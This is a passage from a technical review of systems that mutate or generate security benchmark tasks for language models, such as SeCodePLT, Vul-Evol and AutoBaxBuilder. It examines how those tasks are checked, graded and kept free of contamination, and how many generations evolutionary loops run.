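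The families also did not separate the models especially well. Gemini 3 Pro clearly ranked first and Mistral's Magistral clearly ranked last, but each of the 11 configurations between them was statistically close to its neighbors in the ranking. The high reasoning setting made little difference.

The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about memorization. Honarvar and colleagues do not mention changing the flags, so a model that had memorized Dynastic's flag could presumably have submitted it for any version. But apart from the three challenges that only need to be run, every obfuscated version had a solve rate below 50%, so most runs on the obfuscated Dynastic files cannot have succeeded by recalling the flag. The models may still have memorized the general method, which is the same in every version.

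### SeCodePLT: many versions of a checked task

SeCodePLT makes smaller changes to the code than Evolve-CTF, but it also rewrites the task descriptions. It is designed to turn a set of carefully checked tasks into a much larger one. The benchmark covers 44 types of weakness from the CWE list in Python, C, C++ and Java (*SeCodePLT*, 2024). A model has to write code for a given purpose, determine whether existing code is vulnerable, or repair vulnerable code.

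Each seed contains a description, a vulnerable version of the code, a repaired version, and tests of functionality and security. In one Python task, for example, the function must find a log file in a permitted folder. The repaired version adds the missing check that the file is inside that folder.

Researchers wrote the 153 Python seeds by hand after studying CVEs for each type of weakness. The C and C++ seeds come from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The Java seeds come from the Juliet test suite, a collection of example programs published by the US standards agency NIST. The researchers removed words such as "good" and "bad" from Juliet's function names because those words would have given away the answer.

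#### How it mutates and tests a seed

GPT-4o rewords each description three times, and a language model then writes three versions of the code for each new description, giving up to nine mutants per seed. The model makes minor changes to the code, renaming variables and functions or reordering instructions whose order does not matter. It makes matching changes to the vulnerable code, the repaired code and the tests.

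The system then runs the tests on both versions of the code. Both must work as intended, but only the repaired one may pass the security tests. This kind of paired check confirms that an attack works on vulnerable code and fails on repaired code, which is better evidence than a reference solution alone. If a mutation accidentally removed the weakness, the vulnerable version would pass the security tests and the system would reject the mutant.

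The check has two gaps. For some types of weakness, SeCodePLT uses a fixed rule that looks for suspicious code instead of a test that runs the code. The tests also examine only the code, so they cannot detect a reworded description that leaves out a requirement. SeCodePLT used language models to judge the descriptions, and they rated nearly all of them as relevant to the intended weakness and detailed enough to produce the intended code. By the same method, it found only 68% of the prompts in CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark, relevant to security. But such judges can miss flaws, as the audits of coding benchmarks showed.

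*SeCodePLT* lists about 1,600 human-verified samples and about 5,900 synthesized ones. It does not report how many mutants failed the tests, and the final total does not show this because the system reruns the code mutation after a failure to get a valid replacement.

A failure rate also cannot be calculated from these numbers. Nine mutants from each of 1,600 seeds would make 14,400, far more than the benchmark contains, but another filter removes mutants that are too similar to their seeds. It measures similarity by counting the word changes needed to turn one text into the other, and rejects mutants that score above 0.8.

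#### How new the mutants are

*SeCodePLT* states in its NeurIPS 2025 abstract that each mutant "retains the seed's security semantics", meaning the security-related meaning of the task, and that the mutants are "diverse, unseen instances". The paired check supports the first claim well, at least where it runs the code. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense. A model may never have seen a mutant's exact text, but if it has seen the seed, a paraphrase with new variable names may not make the task much harder. Renaming barely affected the models that Honarvar and colleagues tested, although those models were solving CTF challenges, not writing secure code.

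aiXamine makes similar changes to *Vulnerability Patching*, its test of whether models can repair known weaknesses. It periodically replaces the prompts with paraphrased versions that use different variable names. This should make it harder for a model to recite an answer word for word, but the model can still use a repair it remembers.

Close variants also add less statistical information than their number suggests, because a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. A standard approximation for the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative is

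n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each group of variants, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For illustration, suppose that 5,900 tasks fall into 1,600 equal groups, so that m is about 3.7, and that ρ is 0.9. The 5,900 tasks would then be worth only about 1,700 independent ones, hardly more than the number of groups. The real correlation is unknown, but researchers would need it to say how much precision the mutants add.

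The choice of seeds seems to matter more than the mutations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, repaired 63.9% of the Python tasks on its first attempt but 16.2% of those in C and C++. *SeCodePLT* attributes the general difference between these languages to its C and C++ seeds, which come from real projects and are more complex than handwritten examples. The languages themselves also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. But mutations that only change names and wording are unlikely to make the Python tasks as complex as a real project.

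### Vul-Evol: more complicated tasks with the same type of weakness

Mou, Deng and colleagues gave the language model much more freedom in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025). Their system, Vul-Evol, produced part of CoV-Eval, a benchmark presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference. Other parts of CoV-Eval test whether models can detect, classify and repair weaknesses in code from an earlier study.

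The seeds are 54 unfinished programs, 25 in C and 29 in Python, which cover 18 types of weakness. Comments in each program explain what it should do, and the model under test has to complete it. Each program is designed so that the model could make a particular mistake, such as using memory without checking that it is available. The score, or security rate, is the share of completed programs without the intended type of weakness.

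#### Operations and filters

GPT-4o first slightly changes what a program does and its variables. It then makes the task more complex by adding requirements, replacing a common requirement with a more unusual one, adding steps of reasoning, or demanding greater efficiency in time or memory. Mou and colleagues took these operations from earlier work on generating harder instructions for training language models.

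The result was 270 new tasks, an average of five per seed. Mou and colleagues do not say how many rounds of rewriting they used or how many candidates GPT-4o produced in total. They also do not describe any step that measures the candidates' difficulty and selects the hardest.

In a manual analysis, Mou and colleagues found that about 40% of the mutated programs already contained security features, such as checks on the user's input. These programs are a poor test of whether a model remembers to add such checks. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's own high security standards were responsible.

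The researchers therefore applied three filters. A new task had to differ from the original, GPT-4o had to be able to add something useful when completing it, and the task had to be likely to lead a model into the intended weakness. GPT-4o helped make these judgments, using examples the researchers had written for the last one. Three master's students then checked the tasks by similar standards and found flaws in about 10% of those GPT-4o had approved, which were dropped.

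These filters rely on judgment, whereas SeCodePLT uses tests. Mou and colleagues describe no security tests that run on a vulnerable and a repaired version of each new task, and their account of the filtering includes no reference solution. The human check is valuable, but it does not show whether the weakness would appear in a completed program.

#### More complex tasks, safer answers

By simple measures, the new tasks are more complex than the seeds. They average 27.4 lines, up from 19.5. Together they use 67 different header files, which give a program access to existing code, compared with 23 in the seeds.

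But all 20 models had a higher security rate on the new tasks than on the seeds. The average rose from about 55% to 74%. GPT-4o rose from 66.7% to 74.1%, and the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B rose from 50.0% to 79.3%. The added complexity apparently made the models less likely to make the intended mistake. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

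Part of the increase may come from the grading. Mou and colleagues trained a smaller language model to classify each completed program as secure or insecure. Compared with human experts, it overestimated the security rate by 1.4 percentage points on the seeds and 6.3 points on the new tasks. If these errors are typical, they would explain about 5 points of the 18-point increase.

Another likely reason is that some new tasks still contain security features. Mou and colleagues describe a task intended to produce a NULL pointer dereference, an error that can occur when a program uses memory it failed to obtain. They say the evolved version includes a safety check on the memory allocation, which helps prevent this error. If other tasks contain similar hints, a model could score well even if it would not add such checks unprompted.

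The new tasks may also lead to programs with weaknesses other than the intended ones. The grading model checks only for the type assigned to the task, so it would count a program with some other flaw as secure. Mou and colleagues found unexpected types of weakness in about 8.3% of a sample of completed programs, which they considered acceptable. They do not report separate rates for the seeds and the new tasks, so it is unclear whether the rewriting made this problem worse.

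#### Does training on the tasks help elsewhere?

Mou and colleagues also used Vul-Evol to create training data. They generated new tasks and completed programs, kept the programs that their grading model classified as secure, and trained the older open model Llama-2-7B-chat on them. Its security rate rose from 42.6% to 63.0% on the seed tasks and from 58.9% to 76.3% on the evolved tasks.

The benefit mostly disappeared on other tests. On CyberSecEval the score rose only from 23.4% to 26.3%, and the model's success at repairing vulnerable code fell from 43.0% to 24.5%, possibly because the training contained no repair tasks. Part of the improvement on the evolved tasks may be an artifact, because the same model selected the training examples and graded the results. Training on the data taught the model to do well on similar tasks, but this is weak evidence that those tasks measure secure coding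 more generally.

### Preserving a vulnerability or producing a new one

| | Evolve-CTF | SeCodePLT | Vul-Evol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 16 | about 1,600 | 54 |
| New tasks | 368 | about 5,900 | 270 |
| What changes | Appearance of the code | Wording, names and some instruction order | Purpose, requirements and code |
| What should stay the same | Vulnerability and solution | Weakness and behavior | Type of weakness |
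| Main check | Reference solution | Tests on vulnerable and repaired code | Judgment by a model and people |
| Rounds | One fixed set of versions | One, with failed mutants replaced | No figure |
| Rejected tasks | No figure | No figure | About 10% of those approved by GPT-4o |

A transformation that leaves the vulnerability unchanged avoids drift, but the new task can be no more realistic than its seed. Dynastic is unrealistic, and the loops Evolve-CTF adds do not change that. SeCodePLT's C and C++ mutants start from more realistic seeds because their weaknesses come from real projects. However, the model works on a single function with some surrounding code provided, and does not have to find the weakness in a whole project.

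The rest of a task can become unrealistic even when its vulnerability stays realistic. Programmers rarely write loops that can never run, or give variables random names in several languages. An agent that fails because of such changes might still do well on ordinary software.

Vul-Evol allows more drift because it keeps only the named weakness type (CWE) constant. These types are broad, so two tasks of the same type may require quite different reasoning. A new task might also include the conditions for a weakness but no longer lead the model to introduce it. The higher security rates on the evolved tasks are consistent with this, though the grading errors and remaining security features could also explain them.

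In return, Vul-Evol's tasks are more novel than Evolve-CTF's. They involve different functions and requirements, whereas a solver who knows the answer to an Evolve-CTF seed can use the same approach on every version of it. But Vul-Evol's 270 tasks still cover the same 18 types of weakness, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the 54 seeds restrict the tasks' diversity. Honarvar and colleagues use Evolve-CTF to test whether an agent that solves a challenge can still solve it when the code looks different, and they do not claim to test new security skills.

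Keeping the vulnerability the same lets Honarvar and colleagues measure the effects of renaming and obfuscation separately, because each version differs from another by one known change. If the vulnerability changed as well, a lower score could mean either that the new vulnerability was harder or that the new code was more confusing. However, disguised versions of existing challenges are a limited substitute for new problems when ranking models that already solve the originals.

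Preserving a vulnerability also makes a task much easier to check. A seed comes with evidence that it works, such as a reference solution or a pair of vulnerable and repaired programs. A mutant can reuse that evidence only if the same exploit still applies. BenchEvolver changes the solution to a coding problem, so it needed new tests and independent ways to calculate the answers. Similarly, a system that creates a new vulnerability needs a new exploit and a new repaired program.

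## AutoBaxBuilder, which writes new security tasks from scratch

*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a system that creates security tasks without seeds. For each task, a language model invents a new web application, tests that check whether it works, attacks on it, and vulnerable and repaired versions on which to try the attacks.

The tasks measure whether a model writes secure web applications. The model under test writes a program, and a fixed set of attacks then runs against it.

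AutoBaxBuilder's loops only repair parts of a single task, so it is not an evolutionary system. Selecting the tasks that models fail can cause broken tasks to accumulate, and AutoBaxBuilder avoids this problem because it does no such selection.

### BaxBench, the expert-written original

AutoBaxBuilder's tasks follow the format of an older benchmark, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025). *BaxBench* has 28 scenarios, each specifying the back end (the part that runs on the server) of a web application such as a forum, a shopping cart or a calculator. A model has to build the back end in one of 14 programming frameworks, so there are 28 × 14 = 392 tasks.

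Each scenario has functional tests, which check that the program does its job, and security tests, which are attacks written by experts. A calculator might give correct answers and still be dangerous if it runs any code a user types in. Both kinds of test send requests to the finished program, so they work with any framework. Some security tests also inspect the files the program leaves behind to see whether it stored passwords unprotected.

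A program counts as secure if it passes the functional tests and withstands every attack. The resulting score is an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives may still have an untested weakness. In early 2025, Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. At most 62% of a model's programs worked, and at most 37% both worked and withstood the attacks.

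### Inventing an application and testing that it works

In the published version of AutoBaxBuilder, GPT-5 is the orchestrator, the model that directs the process. It receives the names of existing scenarios, some example vulnerabilities and the desired number of endpoints (the addresses where a back end accepts requests). It proposes an application that a careless programmer could easily make insecure, checks that the idea is new and writes a formal specification. Four models from different companies, including GPT-5, then write reference solutions in Python.

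In the second stage, the orchestrator lists what the application must do and writes a functional test for each requirement. If a reference solution fails a test, either could be wrong. BenchEvolver handles this problem by comparing answers from separate sources. AutoBaxBuilder repairs the solutions first, giving the orchestrator the specification, the program and its execution log, but not the test code. If the orchestrator could read the test code, it might make the program wrong in order to pass a mistaken test.

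The orchestrator examines the tests only after this round of repairs. It judges each test against every reference solution, combines the judgments into one verdict, and then changes either the test or the solutions. Combining the judgments makes it less likely that a test will be tailored to the peculiarities of one program.

For example, one generated scenario is a service that draws small two-part badges. The first functional test required the output to match an example in the specification character for character. The orchestrator later judged this too strict, because the specification did not set details such as the font size. The final test checks that the output is a valid image containing the requested text and color, and that identical requests give identical results.

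At least one reference solution must eventually pass every functional test. Otherwise the system discards the scenario.

### The paired check

In the third stage, the orchestrator looks for likely vulnerabilities in the specification and in each working solution. It writes an attack for each vulnerability and runs it on a reference solution. If the attack succeeds and the weakness is real, the orchestrator repairs the program. If the attack fails because the program is safe, it adds the weakness. Either way, the result is a vulnerable version and a safe version of the same program. The system accepts the attack as a security test only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the safe one. The altered program must also pass the functional tests.

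The orchestrator writes the second version from a description of the weakness, without seeing the attack. If it saw the attack, it might block only that input and leave the weakness in place.

Each repair loop is limited to five rounds. On average, the solutions needed 2.7 rounds and the security tests needed 1.0. The system discarded an average of 1.4 security tests per scenario. For the badge service, it kept a test for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker place code in a page that other people open. It discarded an attack meant to exhaust the server's memory.

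SeCodePLT also uses a paired check, but each of its seeds comes with a vulnerable and a repaired program. In AutoBaxBuilder, one model writes the attack, decides which version is secure and creates the other version, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Systems that build tasks from reported vulnerabilities can use the software developers' repairs instead.

Two of the tests that von Arx and colleagues describe can give wrong results. One checks how a login service handles a malformed email address. It accepts only one error code, although the specification also allows another, so it marks some correct programs as insecure. The other test tries to upload a dangerous file to a service that extracts images from videos. It looks for the file at an address that one reference solution provides but the specification doesn't mention, so the attack fails on programs without that address,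 even if they handle uploads unsafely.

Both tests had passed the paired check, which shows that an attack can distinguish two versions of one program. The attack may still give the wrong answer on programs that other models write.

### Comparison with the experts' tests

To evaluate the generated tests, von Arx and colleagues ran the second and third stages on the 28 BaxBench scenarios, then graded the same model-written programs with both the experts' tests and the generated ones. GPT-5 could not search the web, and its training data ended before BaxBench came out, so it should not have been able to copy the experts' work.

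The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs, well above the roughly 50% expected by chance. That baseline assumes both sets have the generated tests' average pass rate, which was about 45% across ten models.

Much of the disagreement came from four scenarios in which the experts had made mistakes. In one, the test emails violated the official email format, so programs that followed the standard rejected them. In another, the test treated milliseconds as seconds when checking an animation, so it failed nearly every program that had set the speed correctly. The other two had unclear specifications. One of these, read literally, required users to log in before registering an account, and the generated test enforced this. A human programmer would probably have recognized the mistake.

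The security tests differed more, and the generated ones flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' tests did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 60% on security with the experts' tests and 44% with the generated ones, although 81% of its programs worked in both cases.

A stricter test may be more thorough, or it may raise more false alarms. One of the researchers inspected all 71 generated security tests and found only one that was unsound, apparently the login test. In 11 of the 28 scenarios, the generated tests checked for the same vulnerability as the experts' tests but more thoroughly, for instance by trying more kinds of attack. In six scenarios they covered additional types of weakness. For example, BaxBench checked whether a file search service would reveal files outside its own folder, and the generated tests also checked whether a user could make the service run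 commands on the server.

This audit supports the view that the experts had missed real vulnerabilities, but the evidence is limited because only one person did the inspection, and that person was on the team that built the system.

The generated tests also missed some vulnerabilities. Of the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, 164 were insecure according to BaxBench but not the generated tests. That is about 7% of these programs, and a larger share of those that BaxBench marked as insecure. The most common cause was that the generated tests did not check whether passwords were stored in plain text.

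The paired check seems to have caused many of the misses. In 74% of the 164 cases, the orchestrator had considered the vulnerability but discarded a test that did not reliably separate secure from insecure solutions. In only 9% had it never considered the vulnerability. The check therefore probably favors weaknesses that a model can easily demonstrate, insert and remove, even without evolutionary selection.

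### What agreement with BaxBench proves

The comparison is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 can write useful tests for an application someone else has specified. It is weaker evidence about entirely generated tasks, because it did not include the stage where the model invents the application.

BaxBench is also not an independent measure of security in deployed software. Four of the five people who built AutoBaxBuilder had worked on BaxBench, and the new system uses the same task format and similar categories of weakness. If BaxBench overemphasizes some weaknesses and ignores others, the generated tests could match it closely and have the same faults. Because BaxBench contains errors, a better set of tests would sometimes have to differ from it.

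The models also ranked in the same order on both sets of functional tests. This is reassuring, but most reasonable tests would produce roughly the same order, because the models ranged from Qwen2.5 7B, which produced a working program about 5% of the time, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 81%.

### The 40 new scenarios

Von Arx and colleagues then used all three stages to create AutoBaxBench, which combines 40 new scenarios with 14 frameworks to make 560 tasks. Generating a scenario took about two hours and cost $3.90 on average, so the whole set cost less than $160. They estimate that a person needs about 15 minutes to check a generated scenario, compared with three hours to write one by hand. They report manually reviewing six of the 40 scenarios.

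Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored highest. Its results were:

| Scenarios | Number | Average endpoints | Types of weakness per scenario | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, experts' tests | 28 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 81% | 60% |
| BaxBench, generated tests | 28 | 1.9 | No figure | 81% | 44% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 81% | 36% |
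| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 3 | 2.7 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 25% |

Its overall security score was 36%, and the next three models, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 28%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not measure how well current models write secure code.

Most of the fall from 60% on BaxBench to 36% on AutoBaxBench seems to come from stricter tests, not from applications that are harder to secure. Replacing the experts' tests with generated ones on BaxBench's own applications accounts for 16 of the 24 points.

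The difficulty levels are also less clear than their names suggest. The number of endpoints determines the level, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on the medium scenarios than on the easy ones. The hard scenarios did produce a lower security score, but they also test for more types of weakness, so a program has more ways to fail. A rough calculation can separate these effects. If a program's chance of avoiding each type of weakness were the same and independent of the others, that chance would be

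q = (s / p)^(1/k)

where s is the share of programs that work and are secure, p is the share that work, and k is the average number of weakness types per scenario. For the hard scenarios, q = (0.25 / 0.83)^(1/3.5), or about 71%. The figure is about 60% for the easy scenarios and 76% for the medium ones. The real chances are not independent, but the calculation suggests that the hard scenarios may simply contain more opportunities for mistakes, and that the individual weaknesses are no subtler.

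The tasks were still not easy for the models of the time, even with extra tools. Von Arx and colleagues ran two models as coding agents on the BaxBench scenarios and told them to write their own tests. On AutoBaxBuilder's tests, GPT-5's security score rose from 48% to 57%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 54% to 49%.

### Whether the benchmark favors its builders

A model might do unusually well on tasks it helped create, for example because it finds its own specifications easier to understand or avoids the mistakes it had thought to test for. To check for such an advantage, von Arx and colleagues built another 40 scenarios with a completely different group of models. Gemini 3 Pro was the orchestrator and wrote the reference solutions together with Grok 4, Codestral and Llama 3.3 70B.

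They then tested all 14 models on both benchmarks. Six of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had not helped build either one. The researchers used these six to fit a line that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other. The line accounts for a difference in overall difficulty between the benchmarks. If GPT-5 benefited from having built AutoBaxBench, it would score higher there than the line predicts. Neither group of models that had helped build a benchmark deviated systematically from the line.

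The rankings were also very similar. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93 for working programs and 0.91 for secure ones.

This test makes a large advantage for the builders unlikely, but it could have missed a small one because a line based on six models is only approximate. It also cannot detect a bias that all the models share. If no model checks for a certain weakness, both benchmarks will omit it and still agree. The missing test for plain-text passwords may be an example.

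In a similar experiment, the researchers regenerated the tests for the BaxBench scenarios using reference solutions in JavaScript and Go instead of Python. The models' rankings stayed stable, but the coverage changed a little. Only the tests built from JavaScript solutions caught programs that let a user inject operating system commands or program code. A weakness that is rare in the reference solutions' language may therefore go untested in all 14 frameworks.

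### What the reviewers could not agree on

Four people, three of them authors of the paper, also reviewed a random sample of 12 scenarios. Half were BaxBench scenarios with generated tests, and half came from AutoBaxBench. The reviewers judged the functional tests to be correctly written in 98% of cases and the security tests to be sound in 97%.

They were less certain about coverage, meaning whether a security test would catch the same weakness in programs written differently. They rated coverage as high in 71% of their judgments but agreed with each other on only 23% of the tests. Von Arx and colleagues say this is because it is hard to tell when a security test is comprehensive enough. With so little agreement, the 71% figure is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities the tests miss.

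The reviewers called the new applications realistic in 83% of their judgments and unambiguous in 79%, but on each question they agreed about only three of the six scenarios. This small sample is the most direct evidence about whether the invented applications resemble real ones.

The researchers infer from the 97% figure that removing unsound tests could raise security scores by at most about 3 percentage points. This doesn't follow, because a single unsound test can fail every program written for its scenario. If scenarios average about 2.5 security tests and 3% of all tests are unsound, around 8% of scenarios could contain an unsound test.

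Von Arx and colleagues excluded uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) from their main results because it caused so much trouble. This weakness lets an attacker make a program use up its memory or processing time. The generated tests often just sent many requests and measured how much memory the program used. But a server handling many legitimate requests also needs more memory, and protection against floods of requests often lies outside the application. Each of these tests was considered unsound by at least one reviewer.

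The exclusion makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it also shows that the paired check is not enough to establish that a test detects a vulnerability. Some memory tests passed the check because they gave different results for two programs, but people found that the difference they measured was often not a security flaw.

### How other researchers have used the tasks

Von Arx and colleagues call their approach "inherently contamination-free" because it can produce new scenarios whenever the old ones have leaked into training data. But this does not protect a set of scenarios once it is public. Wang, Peng and colleagues reported in *SecureVibe* (September 2026) that they had used AutoBaxBench to train a model to write safer code.

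Their results also offer some evidence about what the tasks measure. They trained Qwen 3.5 35B on part of AutoBaxBench and on tasks derived from real vulnerabilities. On AutoBaxBench tasks kept out of training, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%. On BaxBench, whose scenarios were written by experts, the best trained version gained 6.9 percentage points, less than half as much. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to the expert-written scenarios.

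Part of the improvement came from better programming in general. On the AutoBaxBench tasks, the share of programs that worked rose from 33.7% to 51.0%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose from about 55% to 67%. The training also included tasks from real vulnerabilities, so the results don't isolate the effect of AutoBaxBench.

A team that overlaps with AutoBaxBuilder's found that the security tests needed more work before they could measure each type of weakness separately. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents copy weaknesses from existing code, using 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four frameworks each. An original test could look for several types of weakness but report only the first it found, and different scenarios applied different standards to the same type. The researchers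 split the tests by type, made the standards uniform and checked the results by hand. They also confirmed that the new tests passed programs whose vulnerabilities had been repaired.

In these generated back ends, agents wrote secure programs 7.8 percentage points more often when the neighboring applications were secure than when they were insecure. In real C and C++ projects, the difference was 35.4 points, so a study based only on the generated tasks would have found a much weaker effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the real projects because agents had to use the surrounding code, whereas the neighboring back ends were irrelevant to the task. The languages and types of weakness also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using generated tasks.

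The same experiments show why secure coding and finding vulnerabilities need separate tests. When the researchers asked agents that had written vulnerable code in the C and C++ projects to review their work, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In those cases, they knew enough to recognize the problem but had not applied that knowledge while programming.

### Obvious and subtle weaknesses

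AutoBaxBench covers only web back ends and 11 types of weakness. It omits dangerous file uploads, which BaxBench includes, because the system discourages the orchestrator from proposing applications that need special tools to handle files. Von Arx and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to covering other kinds of software, but they have not tested the system in areas where models struggle to write reference solutions or attacks.

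Some of the weaknesses it does cover are familiar, and models now usually avoid them. For example, in many scenarios more than 95% of the working programs resisted SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Such tests can catch a vulnerable program, but they do little to distinguish good models from one another.

The researchers acknowledge a "remaining asymmetry" between finding deep vulnerabilities in existing code and inventing scenarios that require equally subtle reasoning about security. The system's design may contribute to this, because it asks for applications with an obvious opportunity for attack and keeps only weaknesses that a model can add or remove without breaking the rest of the program. Flaws that arise when several components interact, each looking safe by itself, would be harder to produce this way.

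## How many generations published loops run, and what their scores select for

There is no typical number of generations for producing valid, difficult security tasks. Published loops run from two rounds to more than a thousand generations, but they evolve different things and count in different units. EvoProbe, a public system that evolves CTF challenges, ran for two rounds and had valid tasks after the first.

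### EvoProbe's two rounds of CTF challenges

In *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 17 Cybench challenges as examples and had each model write new ones in six categories, including web security and cryptography. A new challenge had to start properly, and its solution script had to earn the expected score. The researchers dropped any challenge on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview got full marks. AI agents and human reviewers then looked for contradictions and unintended shortcuts. The researchers revised faulty challenges, and the human reviewers decided which to keep.

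The same eight models attempted each surviving challenge three times, earning partial credit on a scale from 0 to 10. A language model summarized where the attempts had stalled and which strategies had worked. In the second round, three of the models wrote new challenges using this feedback.

The models wrote 169 candidates in all, and the researchers kept 48 from the first round and 18 from the second. These counts don't measure how many candidates were valid, because the researchers kept exactly one challenge per category from each model in each round. Without human repairs, the loop might also have produced fewer valid challenges.

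The second round of challenges was harder. The eight solvers averaged 4.07 on the 18 challenges that the three models had written in the first round and 3.59 on their 18 new ones, and every solver scored lower. The share of cases in which a solver succeeded on all three attempts fell from 10.4% to 6.3%, which Guo and colleagues report as a 40% decline. The number of such cases fell from 15 to 9 out of 144 solver-challenge pairs, so a few unusual challenges could account for much of the decline. However, the researchers had picked these three models because their first challenges were the hardest, so chance alone would probably have made the next batch easier.

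The choice of writer mattered more than the extra round. In the first round, other models averaged 3.23 to 4.20 on challenges by the three selected writers and at least 6.37 on challenges by each of the other five.

In the second round, the writers started again from the same 17 Cybench examples and used only the feedback from the first round, rather than modifying its challenges. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drift that might build up when each generation modifies the previous one.

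### What counts as a generation

Comparing raw generation counts across systems is misleading. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) used language models to improve algorithms for cosmology. Its four runs lasted between 233 and 1,165 generations, 2,126 in total, and each generation produced one candidate program.

*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) ran only four generations. Its system makes finance, medical and legal test questions harder while keeping the correct answers the same. Each generation produces 11 variants of a question, so one question can have 44 candidates and a set of 200 questions can have 8,800, about four times as many as in all of MadEvolve's runs.

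A single generation can also include a lot of uncounted work. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) describes a security system that evolves vulnerability-detection programs rather than tasks. Each generation is one committed change, but the agent can edit, test and revise its work repeatedly before committing, within a budget of 2,000 messages. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents run experiments between evaluations of a program. The method matched the final quality of other methods with far fewer evaluations, but at a comparable cost.

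*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, May 2026) introduces TASTE, which writes tasks for agents that use software tools, for example to change a customer's airline booking. TASTE makes 3,000 attempts to generate a plausible sequence of tool calls, learning from a language model's verdict on each. It then selects a varied set of sequences and writes a customer request and database records to fit each one.

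In a final step, TASTE makes the task harder by making the customer vaguer or less cooperative and adding misleading records. If the harder version keeps failing checks that it still works, TASTE tries a milder one, and if that fails too, it keeps the original. The 3,000 attempts and the selection cost about $10 per type of business, as much as generating, hardening and checking four tasks. TASTE does not select hardened versions by how often models fail them.

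*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, April 2026) describes AC/DC, a system that evolves tasks together with the models that solve them. It creates new models by merging existing ones and uses a larger model to write new tasks in science, programming and other subjects. AC/DC ran for 50 generations and updated the tasks every five, so the tasks went through about ten rounds of evolution.

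The table also includes Genesys, the system in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) that evolves language model designs. The table leaves out Vul-Evol, for which Mou and colleagues don't report the number of rounds.

| System | What evolves | Unit | Limit | Number used | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoProbe | CTF challenges | Round | No figure | 2 | No rule given |
| BenchEvolver | Coding problems | Iteration on one seed | 10 | No figure | At the limit, after 4 failures in a row, or after enough success |
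| HARDEN | Finance, medical and legal questions | Generation of 11 variants | 4 | 4 | Fixed number |
| TASTE, sampling | Sequences of tool calls | Attempt | 3,000 | 3,000 | Fixed number |
| TASTE, hardening | Customer service tasks | Attempt on one task | 3 retries for the milder version | No figure | When a version passes, or on return to the original |
| AC/DC | Models and general tasks | Generation, with new tasks every 5 | 50 | 50 | Fixed number |
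| GAVEL | Board games | Generation of 9 mutations | 500 | 500 | Fixed number |
| MadEvolve | Cosmology algorithms | Generation of 1 program | No figure | 233 to 1,165 | Target score, spent budget or lack of progress |
| Genesys | Language model designs | Design | 1,000 in the longest run | 1,000 | Fixed number |

### Why a limit is not the number needed

A limit on the number of generations shows how much computing the researchers were willing to pay for. Dai and colleagues call the limit on runs like theirs "arbitrary" and suggest longer runs as future work. Researchers would have to report in which generation the useful results appeared to show how many generations a system needs.

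Li and colleagues do report this, and the number of generations their system needed varied greatly between problems. In every run, the best program came near the end. A run on radio maps of the universe, for example, found its best program at generation 321 of 342, but it had already achieved almost the same score by generation 52. In the longest run, an important jump came only after about 600 generations.

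The success rate of individual mutations also affects how far a limit goes. If each candidate has the same independent probability p of being an improvement, the chance of at least one improvement in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In MadEvolve's runs, between 13.4% and 30.4% of mutations produced a program better than its parent. At those rates, ten independent attempts would yield at least one improvement about 76% of the time in the least productive run and 97% in the most productive. These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent and improvements usually become rarer as a search goes on.

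A successful run also doesn't prove that all its generations were necessary. HARDEN lowered the models' accuracy on 52.4% of its questions, compared with about 13% when a model rewrote each question once. But HARDEN had 44 attempts per question, while the simpler method had one. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts, as Todd and colleagues did with GAVEL.

### Why searches for better programs run longer

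Program searches probably run longer because small improvements remain useful and easy to measure. A cosmology algorithm that scores 0.959 is better than one that scores 0.958, so the search can continue as long as it has funding.

HARDEN asks a model each question ten times and rejects variants that the model never answers correctly, so the lowest score a variant can have is 10%. Scores change in steps of 10 percentage points, so a question that starts at 100% can become harder by this measure at most nine times.

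Mistakes also have opposite effects in program searches and task searches. A broken program gets a low score and drops out, whereas a broken task looks hard and so can score well. Between 14% and 46% of the programs in MadEvolve's runs failed to work, which did little harm beyond the wasted computation. A task search needs separate checks after every change, and each further change could introduce a fault that the checks miss.

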